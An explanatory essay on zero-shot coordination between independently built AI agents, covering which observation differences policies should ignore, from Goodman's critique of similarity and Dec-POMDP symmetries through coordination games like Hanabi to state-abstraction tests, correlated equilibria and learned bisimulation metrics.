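# Deciding which input differences an AI's decisions should ignore

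## The problem and the games used to study it

In zero-shot coordination, two systems built by different people must work together the first time they meet. Self-driving cars from rival firms face this task on public roads, and so do software agents that run on different companies' language models. Much of the difficulty comes from a choice every builder makes, often without noticing, about which differences between situations should change what the system does and which it should ignore.

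Two robots from different makers meet head-on in a corridor. Each can swerve to its own left, swerve to its own right, or stop. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. Suppose the first robot learned in training to swerve left when the oncoming robot is red and right when it is grey. The second robot is red and always swerves right, so they collide. Colour doesn't affect how two robots fit through a corridor, so the first robot reacted to a difference it should have ignored.

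Suppose the second robot is now grey and carries a crate almost as wide as the corridor. The first robot swerves right, as it would for any grey machine, and hits the crate. This time it ignored a difference that should have made it stop and back out.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a purer case of the first error, in which paint plays no part. Robots that train only with their own team settle at random on swerving left or right. Nothing in the task favours a side, so two robots from separate training runs crash half the time. For the second error, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, discuss a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Waiting works well with human drivers, who take the gap, but two cars that both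 wait get stuck. The cars needed some difference between them to decide which went first. Almost any difference would have worked, such as which car was nearer the gap, provided both cars used it in the same way.

### Alike in what respect?

The obvious rule, to act alike in sufficiently similar situations, is empty as it stands, for reasons the philosopher Nelson Goodman explained in 1972. He called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, which also exists in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020).

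Goodman's core argument is that three ways of defining similarity by shared properties all fail. If two things were similar whenever they shared at least one property, everything would be similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they had to share all their properties, no two things would be similar. The third definition says that one pair is more similar than another when it shares more properties. But if a property is the class of things that have it, every pair shares the same number. In a universe of three objects, A, B and C, the only classes that contain both A and B are the class of A and B and the class of all three. A and C also share exactly two classes, as do B and C. In a universe of n objects, every pair shares 2^(n−2) classes, because each of the remaining n−2 objects can be in or out.

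Goodman argues that which properties are important depends on the context and on the interests of whoever is comparing, so counting only the important ones does not give a fixed way to discard most of these classes. At an airport desk, an onlooker may sort the luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going. Similarly, two glasses of colourless liquid look more like each other than like a third glass of bright red liquid. But if one colourless glass holds water, the other holds hydrochloric acid, and the red one holds water with vegetable dye, a thirsty person should group the red glass with the water.

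Goodman's argument is less damaging than its tone suggests. He grants that talk of similarity is definite once the context fixes the respect in question, and complains only that the word "similar" then adds nothing to naming the shared property. Someone building an AI can accept this, but they have to name the respects that matter, and they need a purpose before they can do so. A red robot and a grey one are alike for someone trying to get past them in a corridor, but not for someone who has to return each machine to its owner, if the owners paint them differently.

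### The standard model of a cooperative task

Researchers in this field write the purpose down as a reward, inside a model with the unlovely name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) sets it out in its usual form. In words, and for the corridor, the ingredients are these:

- states: everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as where both robots are, how fast they move and what they carry;
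- actions: what each agent can do at each step, here swerve left, swerve right or stop;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
- observations: what each agent receives as input at one moment, here a single camera frame, which shows only part of the state;
- a shared reward: one number per step that all agents receive alike, for instance a large penalty for a collision and a small one for every second of delay.

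The model also specifies how the task starts, and either how long it lasts or how much to discount later rewards. "Decentralised" means each agent chooses its own action from its own inputs.

A single frame is rarely enough to act on, because it does not show whether the oncoming robot is speeding up or hesitated a moment ago. An agent therefore relies on its history, the alternating sequence of observations and actions from its first observation to its current one. A policy is a rule that maps an agent's history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

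The model takes that reward as given. If a builder leaves scratched paint out of the reward, the model treats scratches as a difference that does not matter, even if the robot's owner cares about them.

### Invariance, equivariance and symmetry

A decision rule is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect its decision. If f is the rule and g the change, then f(g(x)) = f(x) for an input x. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that recognises objects, which should be invariant to the exact camera angle.

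A policy f is equivariant if its decision changes in step with its input: f(g(x)) = g(f(x)). Hu and colleagues use a robot on a square grid with a goal in the middle of the room. A robot to the left of the goal should move right. If the room is mirrored, the robot is to the right of the goal and should move left. An equivariant policy makes that switch, whereas an invariant policy, which makes the same decision in both rooms, would keep moving right, into the wall.

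A symmetry is a property of the task, whereas invariance and equivariance are properties of the policy. A symmetry is a relabelling φ of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. The probability of moving from φ(s) to φ(s′) under φ(a) must equal the probability of moving from s to s′ under a, and the rewards must match too. Observations must correspond in the same way. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also requires corresponding states to be equally likely at the start. The left-right flip of the grid is a symmetry when the goal is in the middle, but not when the goal is against the left wall, because the flip would move it to the right wall.

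When a task has a symmetry, its options often differ only in their labels. A label is a name, position, order or wording that affects neither rewards nor dynamics. If partners need to pick the same option, they need a convention, which is a choice among equally good ways of coordinating that works only if they all make it.

### Self-play and cross-play

Agents usually learn cooperative tasks by training together as a team. The self-play score is the result when an agent plays with the partner it trained with, or with a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the result when agents from separate training runs or separate builders play together. Forkel and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a game of one move, in which both players choose at the same time and both receive the number shown:

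| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A picks 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| A picks 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two players who train together end up both picking option 1 or both picking option 2, which gives a self-play score of 2. When a player from a "1" team is paired with a player from a "2" team, the cross-play score is −2. In a large population split evenly between the two habits, the average score is 0. Option 3 always gives 1. Swapping the names of options 1 and 2 is a symmetry of this game, and "always pick 3" is the only one of the three fixed choices that the swap leaves unchanged.

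In games where the two players have different roles, cross-play averages over both seatings: A's first player with B's second, and B's first with A's second. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of coordination in a cooperative cooking game, treats the difference between the self-play and cross-play scores as a quantity of interest in its own right. A large gap is bad news. As Hu and colleagues argue, if two runs of the same training method cannot work together, they are unlikely to work with a partner from a different method, let alone with a person. A small gap is weaker evidence, since the usual experiment pairs runs of one program that differ only in their random seed, the number that starts off the program's random choices. Hence the question in the title of *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*

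### The lever game

In one game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Hu and colleagues used this game in 2020 to introduce other-play, a method for training agents to work with partners who may make arbitrary choices differently.

Without shared labels, nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another, so a player who wants one of them can only pick at random. If both players do this, they match with probability 1/9, and their expected payoff is 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11. The odd lever is different from all the others, so two players who both reason this way choose it every time and receive 0.9.

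Both players do best by always pulling the odd lever, rather than sometimes choosing among the other nine. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the nine, the expected payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is 1/9 at p = 0, falls to a little under 0.1 at p ≈ 0.11, and then rises to 0.9 at p = 1. The odd lever would remain the right choice as long as its payoff was above 1/9.

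Self-play gets this wrong because a team that trains together can easily agree on one of the levers that pay 1, so it has no reason to choose the one that pays 0.9. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the odd lever earns no reward with a partner from a population of self-play agents, because none of them ever pulls it. The best reply to such a partner is to pick among the other nine levers. Earning the 0.9 depends on a partner who follows the same reasoning and expects it in return. This requires something close to common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

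### The cat-and-dog game

Unlike the lever game, the game in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) has private information. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty for either. She can also remove the barrier so that Bob sees the pet, for a penalty of 5, or quit for a reward of 1. Unless she quits, Bob then guesses the pet, for a reward of 10 if right and −10 if wrong, or quits for 0.5.

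The light could convey the answer perfectly if both players knew whether "on" meant cat or dog. Teams that train together settle on one meaning and score 10. When paired with partners from other training runs, the same agents scored 10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest.

Working backwards from Bob's choice shows that the safe course is to remove the barrier. If Bob has no idea which code Alice uses, a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he does better to quit for 0.5. A signal is therefore worth 0.5 to the pair, less than the 1 they get from quitting at once. Removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5 with any competent partner. The same light can mean different things depending on the policy of whoever operates it, and Bob cannot infer that policy from his history.

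Language models also have trouble with this. Hayler and colleagues recorded an episode in which Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, assumed the usual reading was that "on" means cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called the opposite code the natural one. Gemini even wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to choose either code.

Payoffs and expected scores vary by study. Hayler and colleagues keep the original payoffs. Forkel and colleagues give 1 if Bob quits and subtract 3 for the reveal in one version and 8 in another, which makes the safe course worth 7 or 2. (If quitting at once earns 1, revealing stops being worthwhile when the deduction exceeds 9.) Some related games change more than the payoffs. In the *OvercookedV2* version, Alice presses one of several equivalent buttons to light one of twice as many bulbs. Bob can tell the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the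 players need no convention.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a commercial card game for two to five players, and the main large test in this field. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own.

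On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses up one of eight tokens. A discard recovers a token. If a played card fits on a stack, it extends the stack; if not, the team loses one of its three lives. Every card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25. Under the published rules, which *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also follows, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Some studies let the team keep its points, so their average scores are not comparable with those recorded under the published rules.

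Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. For example, "This card is green" can come to mean "play this card" if the partner knows the code.

The colours are interchangeable, since any of their 120 permutations leaves the game unchanged. If red and blue are swapped in the cards, a policy that respects this symmetry swaps them in its hints too. The ranks are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to come before a 2 and there are more 1s than 5s, so an agent that treated ranks like colours would ignore an important difference.

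Self-play agents make the opposite mistake and give the colours private meanings. Hu and colleagues found a pair in which one agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". The twelve agents in that group were trained by the same method, with varied network designs and seeds, and averaged 23.97 points in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. Training has improved a good deal since 2020. For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues report 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, though their runs shared one network design and differed only in the seed.

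## When two observations can be treated as the same

The rules of Hanabi make it clear that colours can be swapped but ranks cannot. In most tasks it is less clear which differences can be ignored, so a builder who wants to ignore one needs a test that shows what the agent would lose. For an agent that acts alone, researchers have worked out a set of exact tests, from strict to loose, and they know what the agent loses under each. Teams are harder because what one agent can safely ignore depends on what the others ignore.

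### An agent on its own

When an agent sees the whole state, its observation is equivalent to the state. Its task is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a Dec-POMDP with one agent and nothing hidden. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classified the known ways of merging states by what each preserves.

The strictest is model-irrelevance, also known as bisimulation. Two states s and t belong in the same group if, for every action a, they give the same expected reward and the same chance of moving to each group G:

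R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

This definition is circular, because one has to know the groups to form them. The circularity is harmless when there is only one agent. Several groupings may satisfy the definition, including the one that merges nothing, and the builder can choose the coarsest without losing any reward.

The looser tests compare action values. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. One test merges two states if Q* is the same in both for every action. A looser one requires only that the states share a best action and that this action is worth the same in both. The loosest requires only a shared best action. (A fifth test, which sits between model-irrelevance and equal Q*, requires equal action values under every policy and not just the best one.)

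Five warehouse rooms illustrate which observations each test treats as the same. In each room, a robot turns left or right and collects the reward shown. Its task then ends, unless it turned left in room C, in which case it still has a box to open.

| Room | Turn left | Turn right | Strictest test that merges it with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | |
| B, the same with blue walls | 10 | 0 | Same rewards and transitions |
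| C | 0 now, then 10 for opening the correct box | 0 | Same optimal action values |
| D | 10 | 4 | Same best action, with the same value |
| E | 2 | 0 | Same best action |

Merging B with A loses only the colour of the walls. If C is added, the robot can no longer tell when its reward will arrive, or predict how a clumsier policy would do, such as one that opens the wrong box. If D is added, the robot also can't tell how much it would lose by making a wrong turn, which is 10 in room A but only 6 in room D. If E is added, it can't tell a room worth 10 from a room worth 2.

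Merging two observations that share a best action but differ in value can make a planner choose badly. Suppose the robot starts at an entrance with two corridors. One gives no reward and leads to A, for a total of 10. The other gives a reward of 5 and leads to E, for a total of 7. A planner that has merged A and E assigns them the same value v, so it compares v with 5 + v and takes the second corridor. The robot then correctly turns left in E, but its total is 7 instead of the 10 it could have had by going to A.

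Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, point out that the best-action test guarantees that the merged states can represent an optimal policy, but not that an agent working with those states will find it.

Theorems restated by Walsh, Li and Littman in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* support this. Planning on the merged states gives an optimal policy for the original task under every test except the loosest. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy under the three strictest tests. If the test is "same best action, with the same value", its estimates may never settle unless the agent explores in a fixed way. For example, turning right is worth 0 in room A and 4 in room D, so the estimate for the merged room depends on how often the robot visits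 each. The action Q-learning ranks highest is still the best one. Under the loosest test, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy.

Walsh and his co-authors also apply the tests to a small grid world. Each state has an X position, a Y position, a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter can each take d values. The test of equal Q* drops the counter but keeps the colour, because one action has a larger penalty the higher the colour number. A good agent never takes that action, so the next test drops the colour as well. The best-action test keeps only X, and a planner that knows only X ends up with a worse policy.

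Cao and Zhou propose a test that compares differences between action values. A room where left is worth 15 and right is worth 5 would join room A, since left beats right by 10 in both. Hospital discharge shows why this might be useful. Which patient should stay another day depends on how much the extra day lowers the risk of readmission, not on how high the risk is to begin with. Their test preserves how much value a wrong action loses, which the best-action test discards. It still discards how much each room is worth, so a planner that works only with the merged states can make mistakes here too. Cao and Zhou therefore estimate action values from the full state first and only then look for a simpler description of the differences.

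Abel notes in his thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that merging situations by best action gives the smallest task that still contains an optimal policy, but one has to solve the original task first to know which actions are best. That effort is worthwhile if the builder wants to reuse the list of irrelevant features in later tasks, as Walsh and his co-authors do, but not otherwise. Exact tests also find nothing to merge where no two situations are exactly alike, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), and others relax the tests to measure how far apart situations are.

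### An agent with partners

In a team, an agent sees only part of the state, and its reward also depends on what its partners do. Their actions depend on their own histories, which it cannot see either. In 2009 Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan gave a test that takes account of both. Two histories h and h′ of one agent can be merged without loss if

P(s, k | h) = P(s, k | h′)

for every state s and every combination k of the partners' histories.

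The agent loses no expected reward by treating h and h′ as the same. For any fixed partner policies and any plan the agent follows from now on, the plan's expected reward given s and k is the same whether the agent's own history was h or h′. Each combination of s and k also has the same probability after h as after h′, so the plan's average reward is the same after either history. A plan that is best after h is therefore also best after h′.

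Suppose two robots stand before two doors, with a machine running behind one of them. Each robot listens several times, and each reading points to the correct door 85% of the time, independently of all the others. A robot returns to even odds whether it hears "left, right" or "right, left", and it can infer the same things about what its partner heard in either case. Its decisions can therefore ignore the order of the readings. After five readings, there are 32 possible histories but only six groups, one for each number of "lefts".

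*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, by Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, builds this kind of merging into a planner and reports exponential speedups. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) still relies on it, but notes that even after merging, a planner must in general choose actions for exponentially many histories.

Teams also have a counterpart to room C, where only the timing of the reward differs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players can match on either of two options. Matching on the first gives a reward of 1 immediately, and matching on the second gives the same reward one step later. The total is equal either way, so separate teams can settle on different options, just as they would if swapping the options were a symmetry. Strictly, it isn't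 one, because the rewards at each step differ. The paper therefore widens the definition of symmetry to include relabellings that turn the best policies into equally good ones.

### The payoff-relevant past

Economists faced a similar question when studying long-running games, such as price wars, in which everyone can see what has happened so far. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) wanted a general definition of the part of the past that matters. They complain that people had until then mostly decided case by case which variables to include.

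Maskin and Tirole's definition sorts histories into groups. A grouping is consistent if each player has the same preferences over plans for the rest of the game after any two histories in the same group, provided all the other players respond only to which group the history is in. The payoff-relevant partition is the coarsest consistent grouping, which they prove is unique. Intuitively, if everyone else distinguishes fewer histories, the remaining player has fewer distinctions to keep track of.

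Only preferences have to match, so the size of the stakes can differ. By this standard, rooms A and E are the same, since dividing every reward by five changes nobody's choice. The players avoid the planner's mistake at the entrance because they still use the true payoffs to decide where to go.

Maskin and Tirole's main reason for choosing the coarsest grouping is simplicity. Players who use it never engage in "bootstrapping", Maskin and Tirole's term for each player responding to some variable only because the others do. They also argue that bygones should be bygones, so that two situations with the same future should be played in the same way however they came about, and that "minor causes should have minor effects". The restriction is also practical because it often removes most of a game's many equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own).

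Maskin and Tirole quote an objection from Ariel Rubinstein about learning. Suppose a bargainer's supposed strategy is to demand half the surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% seventeen times in a row. A partner who treats that past as irrelevant must still expect a demand for half. Maskin and Tirole reply that this describes a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. Past demands are then evidence about those preferences, and a suitable version of their concept lets beliefs change. The reply seems right, but it leaves an agent little to ignore about a stranger's past, because an agent that doesn't know how its partner was built has reason to treat almost anything the partner has done as relevant.

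Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris offer a different defence in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games*. They grant that strategies which respond to irrelevant history, such as punishments for past behaviour, greatly enlarge the set of possible equilibria. They then add to each player's payoffs a small random part that only that player knows. In games where players move in turn and at most one of them is there for the long run, only the equilibria that ignore irrelevant history survive this change. The result does not cover simultaneous moves, as when two cars reach a crossing at the same moment.

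### The crossing

Two identical cars arrive at a narrow crossing from opposite sides. They succeed if exactly one of them goes. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, they are stuck. Because they run the same policy, without any cue they must each go with the same probability p. They then succeed with probability 2p(1 − p). The highest this can be is ½, when each tosses a fair coin.

Now add a traffic light that shows green to one car and red to the other, at random. It has no effect on the road, the cars or the reward. The chances of success are then as follows:

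| | Other car tosses a coin | Other car heeds the light |
|---|---|---|
| This car tosses a coin | ½ | ½ |
| This car heeds the light | ½ | 1 |

If only one car heeds the light, the other does the opposite of it half the time, so the light gains them nothing.

Whether a builder should treat red and green as the same observation depends on whether the other car heeds the light. If the other car ignores it, the AI loses nothing by ignoring it too, but if the other car heeds it, ignoring it halves the chance of success. Both cars ignoring the light and both heeding it are each self-consistent, so the builder can't tell which will happen from the road and the rewards alone.

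The first of these is fragile because a car that starts to heed the light on its own loses nothing, but a small cost changes that. Suppose reading the light costs c per crossing, for the camera and its upkeep. Against a car that tosses coins, heeding the light yields ½ − c, which is worse than the ½ from ignoring it. Against a car that heeds the light, heeding it yields 1 − c, which is better than ½ as long as c is below ½. So when both cars toss coins, neither builder has a reason to change alone, though both would be better off changing together.

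The two multi-agent tests give different results for the light. Maskin and Tirole's partition merges red and green because it is the coarsest grouping that holds together, which leaves the cars flipping coins. The test of Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan keeps them apart because red in one car's history means green in the other's. But if the other car's builder never fitted a camera that can see the light, that car's history contains no green, and the same test merges the two colors. The result therefore depends on what the other builder has already decided to leave out, and that builder has the same problem. The coarsest grouping loses half the reward here, although it loses none for a lone agent.

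The builders also can't have one car heed the light while the other ignores it. Maskin and Tirole prove that in games where players who move at the same time can affect each other's choices, a consistent grouping of histories has to be the same for all of them. If one player distinguishes two histories, that player can act differently after each, so the other faces two different problems and has to distinguish them too.

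The light helps only if it shows the two cars different colours. If both saw the same colour, identical cars would still go with equal probability at each colour. The cars must also agree on which colour means go. If one goes on green and the other on red, they either both go or both wait, so they fail every time, which is worse than tossing coins.

### Correlated equilibrium and sunspots

Game theorists have a name for an arrangement like the traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive signals that have no bearing on the payoffs, each acts on their own signal, and none can gain by acting differently as long as the others keep to the arrangement. The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Forges and Ray (2024), in an anniversary article that borrows Aumann's title, go through one of his examples, with the row player's payoff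 given first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without signals, the best equilibrium gives each player 14/3, or about 4.67. With signals, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The row player learns only whether the pick was A, and the column player learns only whether it was C. The row player chooses Bottom on A and Top otherwise, while the column player chooses Right on C and Left otherwise. The payoffs are (7, 2) on A, (6, 6) on B and (2, 7) on C, so each player averages 5.

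Neither player gains by deviating. A row player who hears "not A" thinks B and C are equally likely, so Top is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, compared with 3.5 for Bottom and 1.5 for Middle. After hearing "A", Bottom is worth 7 and no other move is worth more. By symmetry, the same reasoning applies to the column player. A builder who removed the device's message from the inputs because it affects no payoff would lose this gain.

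People seem willing to follow such signals. Forges and Ray report that in laboratory experiments where a mediator gives recommendations, the great majority of subjects follow them, though it is hard to establish why. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to introduce a signal, but the subjects were invited to follow it, and two builders who have never spoken have not been.

In economics, the irrelevant signal is called a "sunspot". *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Cass and Shell, 1983) showed that random events can affect an economy even when they leave tastes, technology and resources unchanged and everyone in it is fully rational. According to *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007), the name is a joke about the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who tried to explain the business cycle by real sunspots. Shell also connects the sunspot literature to the one on correlated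 equilibrium. In a standard model of markets, players can achieve anything by responding to sunspots that they can achieve by a correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true.

Cass and Shell proved that sunspots have no effect in a finite economy with well-behaved preferences and production, markets for every contingency, and people who agree on how likely the sunspots are. If two traders disagree about the odds, they will bet with each other, and what each can afford will then depend on the sunspots. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, found that in a simple model economy sunspots affect the outcome if and only if people observe them differently. The crossing is somewhat similar, since a lamp that looks the same from both cars doesn't help them.

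Ignoring a shared signal can be the better of the two self-consistent choices, even though heeding it is better at a traffic light. In a bank run, depositors may rush to withdraw after an event that gives no information about the bank's health, because each expects the others to rush. Most of them would be better off if everybody had ignored the event. Shell reports work with James Peck on what a bank should do about this. The best contract with depositors leaves a run possible if such a panic is unlikely, but changes the terms to prevent runs if it is likely.

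## Measuring how different two observations are

Real inputs rarely match exactly. Two photographs of the same empty corridor, taken a second apart, can differ in thousands of pixels. Designers therefore use a similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between two observations or states, and a threshold. The system treats two observations as the same if their distance is below the threshold.

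### Specified or learned

A builder can specify the metric directly. It may be a physical tolerance, such as treating two positions of an oncoming robot as the same if they are less than two centimetres apart, because the steering can't correct anything finer. It may be a rule that gives distance zero to any two frames that differ only in paint, or a formula over named features. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example that uses the difference between two applicants' experience, divided by the largest such difference in the dataset.

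The main advantage of a written metric is that anyone can read it, argue with it and compute the same number from it, provided they use the same data. In the hiring example, two applicants five years apart differ by 0.5 on this feature if the largest gap in the data is ten years, but by only 0.125 if a new applicant increases the largest gap to forty years. Two firms that use the same formula on different files can therefore get different distances.

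Written metrics work poorly when nobody can list the features that matter. A camera image, for example, has no separate field recording whether a corridor is blocked. Counting the pixels that differ doesn't solve this, because a dark crate blocking a dim corridor may change fewer pixels than a coat of red paint. Fairness auditors have a similar problem. According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), metrics made for the task are rarely available, so audits usually compare each person with their nearest neighbours in whatever features the data contain.

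The alternative is to learn the metric from the consequences of actions. A learned metric works on images and needs no list of features, but it depends on the rewards, the training data and the behaviour of the agent that collected the data. It is also much harder for someone else to reproduce.

### The bisimulation metric

In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup turned bisimulation, the strictest of the exact tests, into a distance, which has become the best-studied metric of this kind. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

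d(s, t) = maxₐ { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) }

Here R is the expected reward, P is the distribution of next states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Taking the maximum selects the action for which s and t differ most.

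The definition of d refers to d itself, but it still gives a single answer when the discount γ is below 1. Setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly converges to that answer. Tao and colleagues bound the error after n rounds by γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward gap. With a discount of 0.9 and a largest gap of 1, the error is below 0.01 after 66 rounds. The undiscounted case requires different mathematics. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) builds an undiscounted metric from zero-sum games, so far only for finite sets of states and actions.

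If each action leads to one definite next state, W is the distance between the two next states. Suppose there is only one action, the discount is 0.9, and two states differ in reward by 0.1 now, by 0.5 at the next step and not at all after that. The next states are 0.5 apart, so the current states are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 apart.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that two views that differ only in their background have distance 0, provided the background changes by itself and affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the state. The distances are calculated in rounds, and all of them start at zero. In each round, the reward gap between the two views is zero, and their possible next views can be paired so that both members of every pair show the same situation. Moving probability within these pairs adds nothing to the distance, so it stays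 at zero.

The distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their optimal values, so merging close states never combines states with very different values. The distance can, however, be much larger than that difference. In the warehouse example, turning left earned 10 immediately in room A, but in room C the robot had to open a box before earning it. With a discount of 0.9, the rooms are worth 10 and 9, yet their distance is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 because the rewards differ by 10 at both the first and second steps. A low threshold for merging would keep these rooms separate, even though the robot should turn left in both.

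Taking the maximum over actions is also hard to compute, and it counts differences that a good agent never encounters. In 2020 Castro replaced the maximum with an average over the actions a given policy takes. In both rooms A and D, turning left gives a reward of 10, but turning right gives 0 in A and 4 in D. The rooms are 4 apart under the original metric, but under Castro's version they are 0 apart for a robot that always turns left and 2 apart for one that chooses by tossing a coin. Most learned versions build on Castro's.

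### Training a network to reproduce the distance

Nobody can fill in a table of distances for every pair of images. Researchers instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, or code, so that the distances between codes match the metric. In outline, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw two past experiences from memory, each with an image, an action, a reward and the image that followed.
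2. Measure the distance between the codes of the two current images.
3. Compute a target, which is the gap between the two rewards plus γ times the distance between the codes of the next images.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the squared difference between the distance and the target, while holding the target fixed.

If the codes are 0.8 apart and the target is 0.55, the squared error is 0.0625 and the adjustment moves the codes closer together. The target relies on the encoder's distances for the next step, so the targets are poor early on and improve as the encoder does. The agent's policy takes the codes as input, so it is likely to act similarly on images with similar codes.

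Computing W exactly is too slow for this, and the faster alternatives have side effects. The MICo method pairs the possible next states at random instead of choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to X or Y, which are 1 apart, and we compare it with an exact copy of itself. The best pairing matches X with X and Y with Y, so the distance is 0. Random pairing matches X with Y half the time, so with a discount of 0.9 the state is 0.45 away from its own copy.

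### Results on tasks with distractions

Luo and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, with 370 task configurations. They tested five methods that learn such metrics, and two that don't, on tasks where a simulated body has to run, balance or reach. They added random numbers to the sensor readings, or put photographs, driving videos or random static behind the body.

The metric methods did not stand out as a group. SimSR was best on most tasks with sensor readings, and RAP was best on most tasks with images, although Luo and colleagues note that the published settings they used for RAP almost disable its metric. DBC, the usual representative of the approach, consistently came last. DeepMDP, which has no metric, did well by training the encoder to predict rewards and the code for the next observation. On a difficult finger-turning task, its score rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000 when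 Luo and colleagues also rescaled the codes to a standard spread. SimSR scored 885 without that rescaling and 917 with it.

One study tested what the metric itself contributes by training an encoder on the metric loss alone, alongside an agent that did not use that encoder. It then compared Pos, the average distance between views of the same situation with different noise, with Neg, the average distance between random pairs of views. The score, (Neg − Pos)/(Neg + Pos), is 1 for an encoder that ignores all the noise and 0 for one that doesn't separate the two kinds of pair. The metric alone removed some noise, but less than training the encoder to predict its own encoding of the next observation. Adding the metric to that prediction generally did not improve the result further. So a builder who only wants a network to ignore backgrounds has little reason to start with a learned metric. The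 score is useful with any method, since it requires only a way to change the background without changing the situation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the weakness to the formula. Castro's version compares average rewards, which can hide a difference that matters. Suppose a robot in the corridor earns 1 for swerving left in one state, 1 for swerving right in the other, and 0 for stopping in either. A half-trained policy that stops half the time and otherwise swerves the correct way has an average reward of ½ in both states, so the reward gap is 0. If nothing differs afterwards, the metric treats the two states as identical even though they need opposite actions.

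Zhang and colleagues compare the rewards action by action and average the gaps. The four equally likely pairs of rewards have gaps of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the reward gap becomes ½. But the same calculation gives ½ for a state and its exact copy, because the policy picks an action for each separately. The new formula distinguishes more observations, but it can give a positive distance to two that differ only in background.

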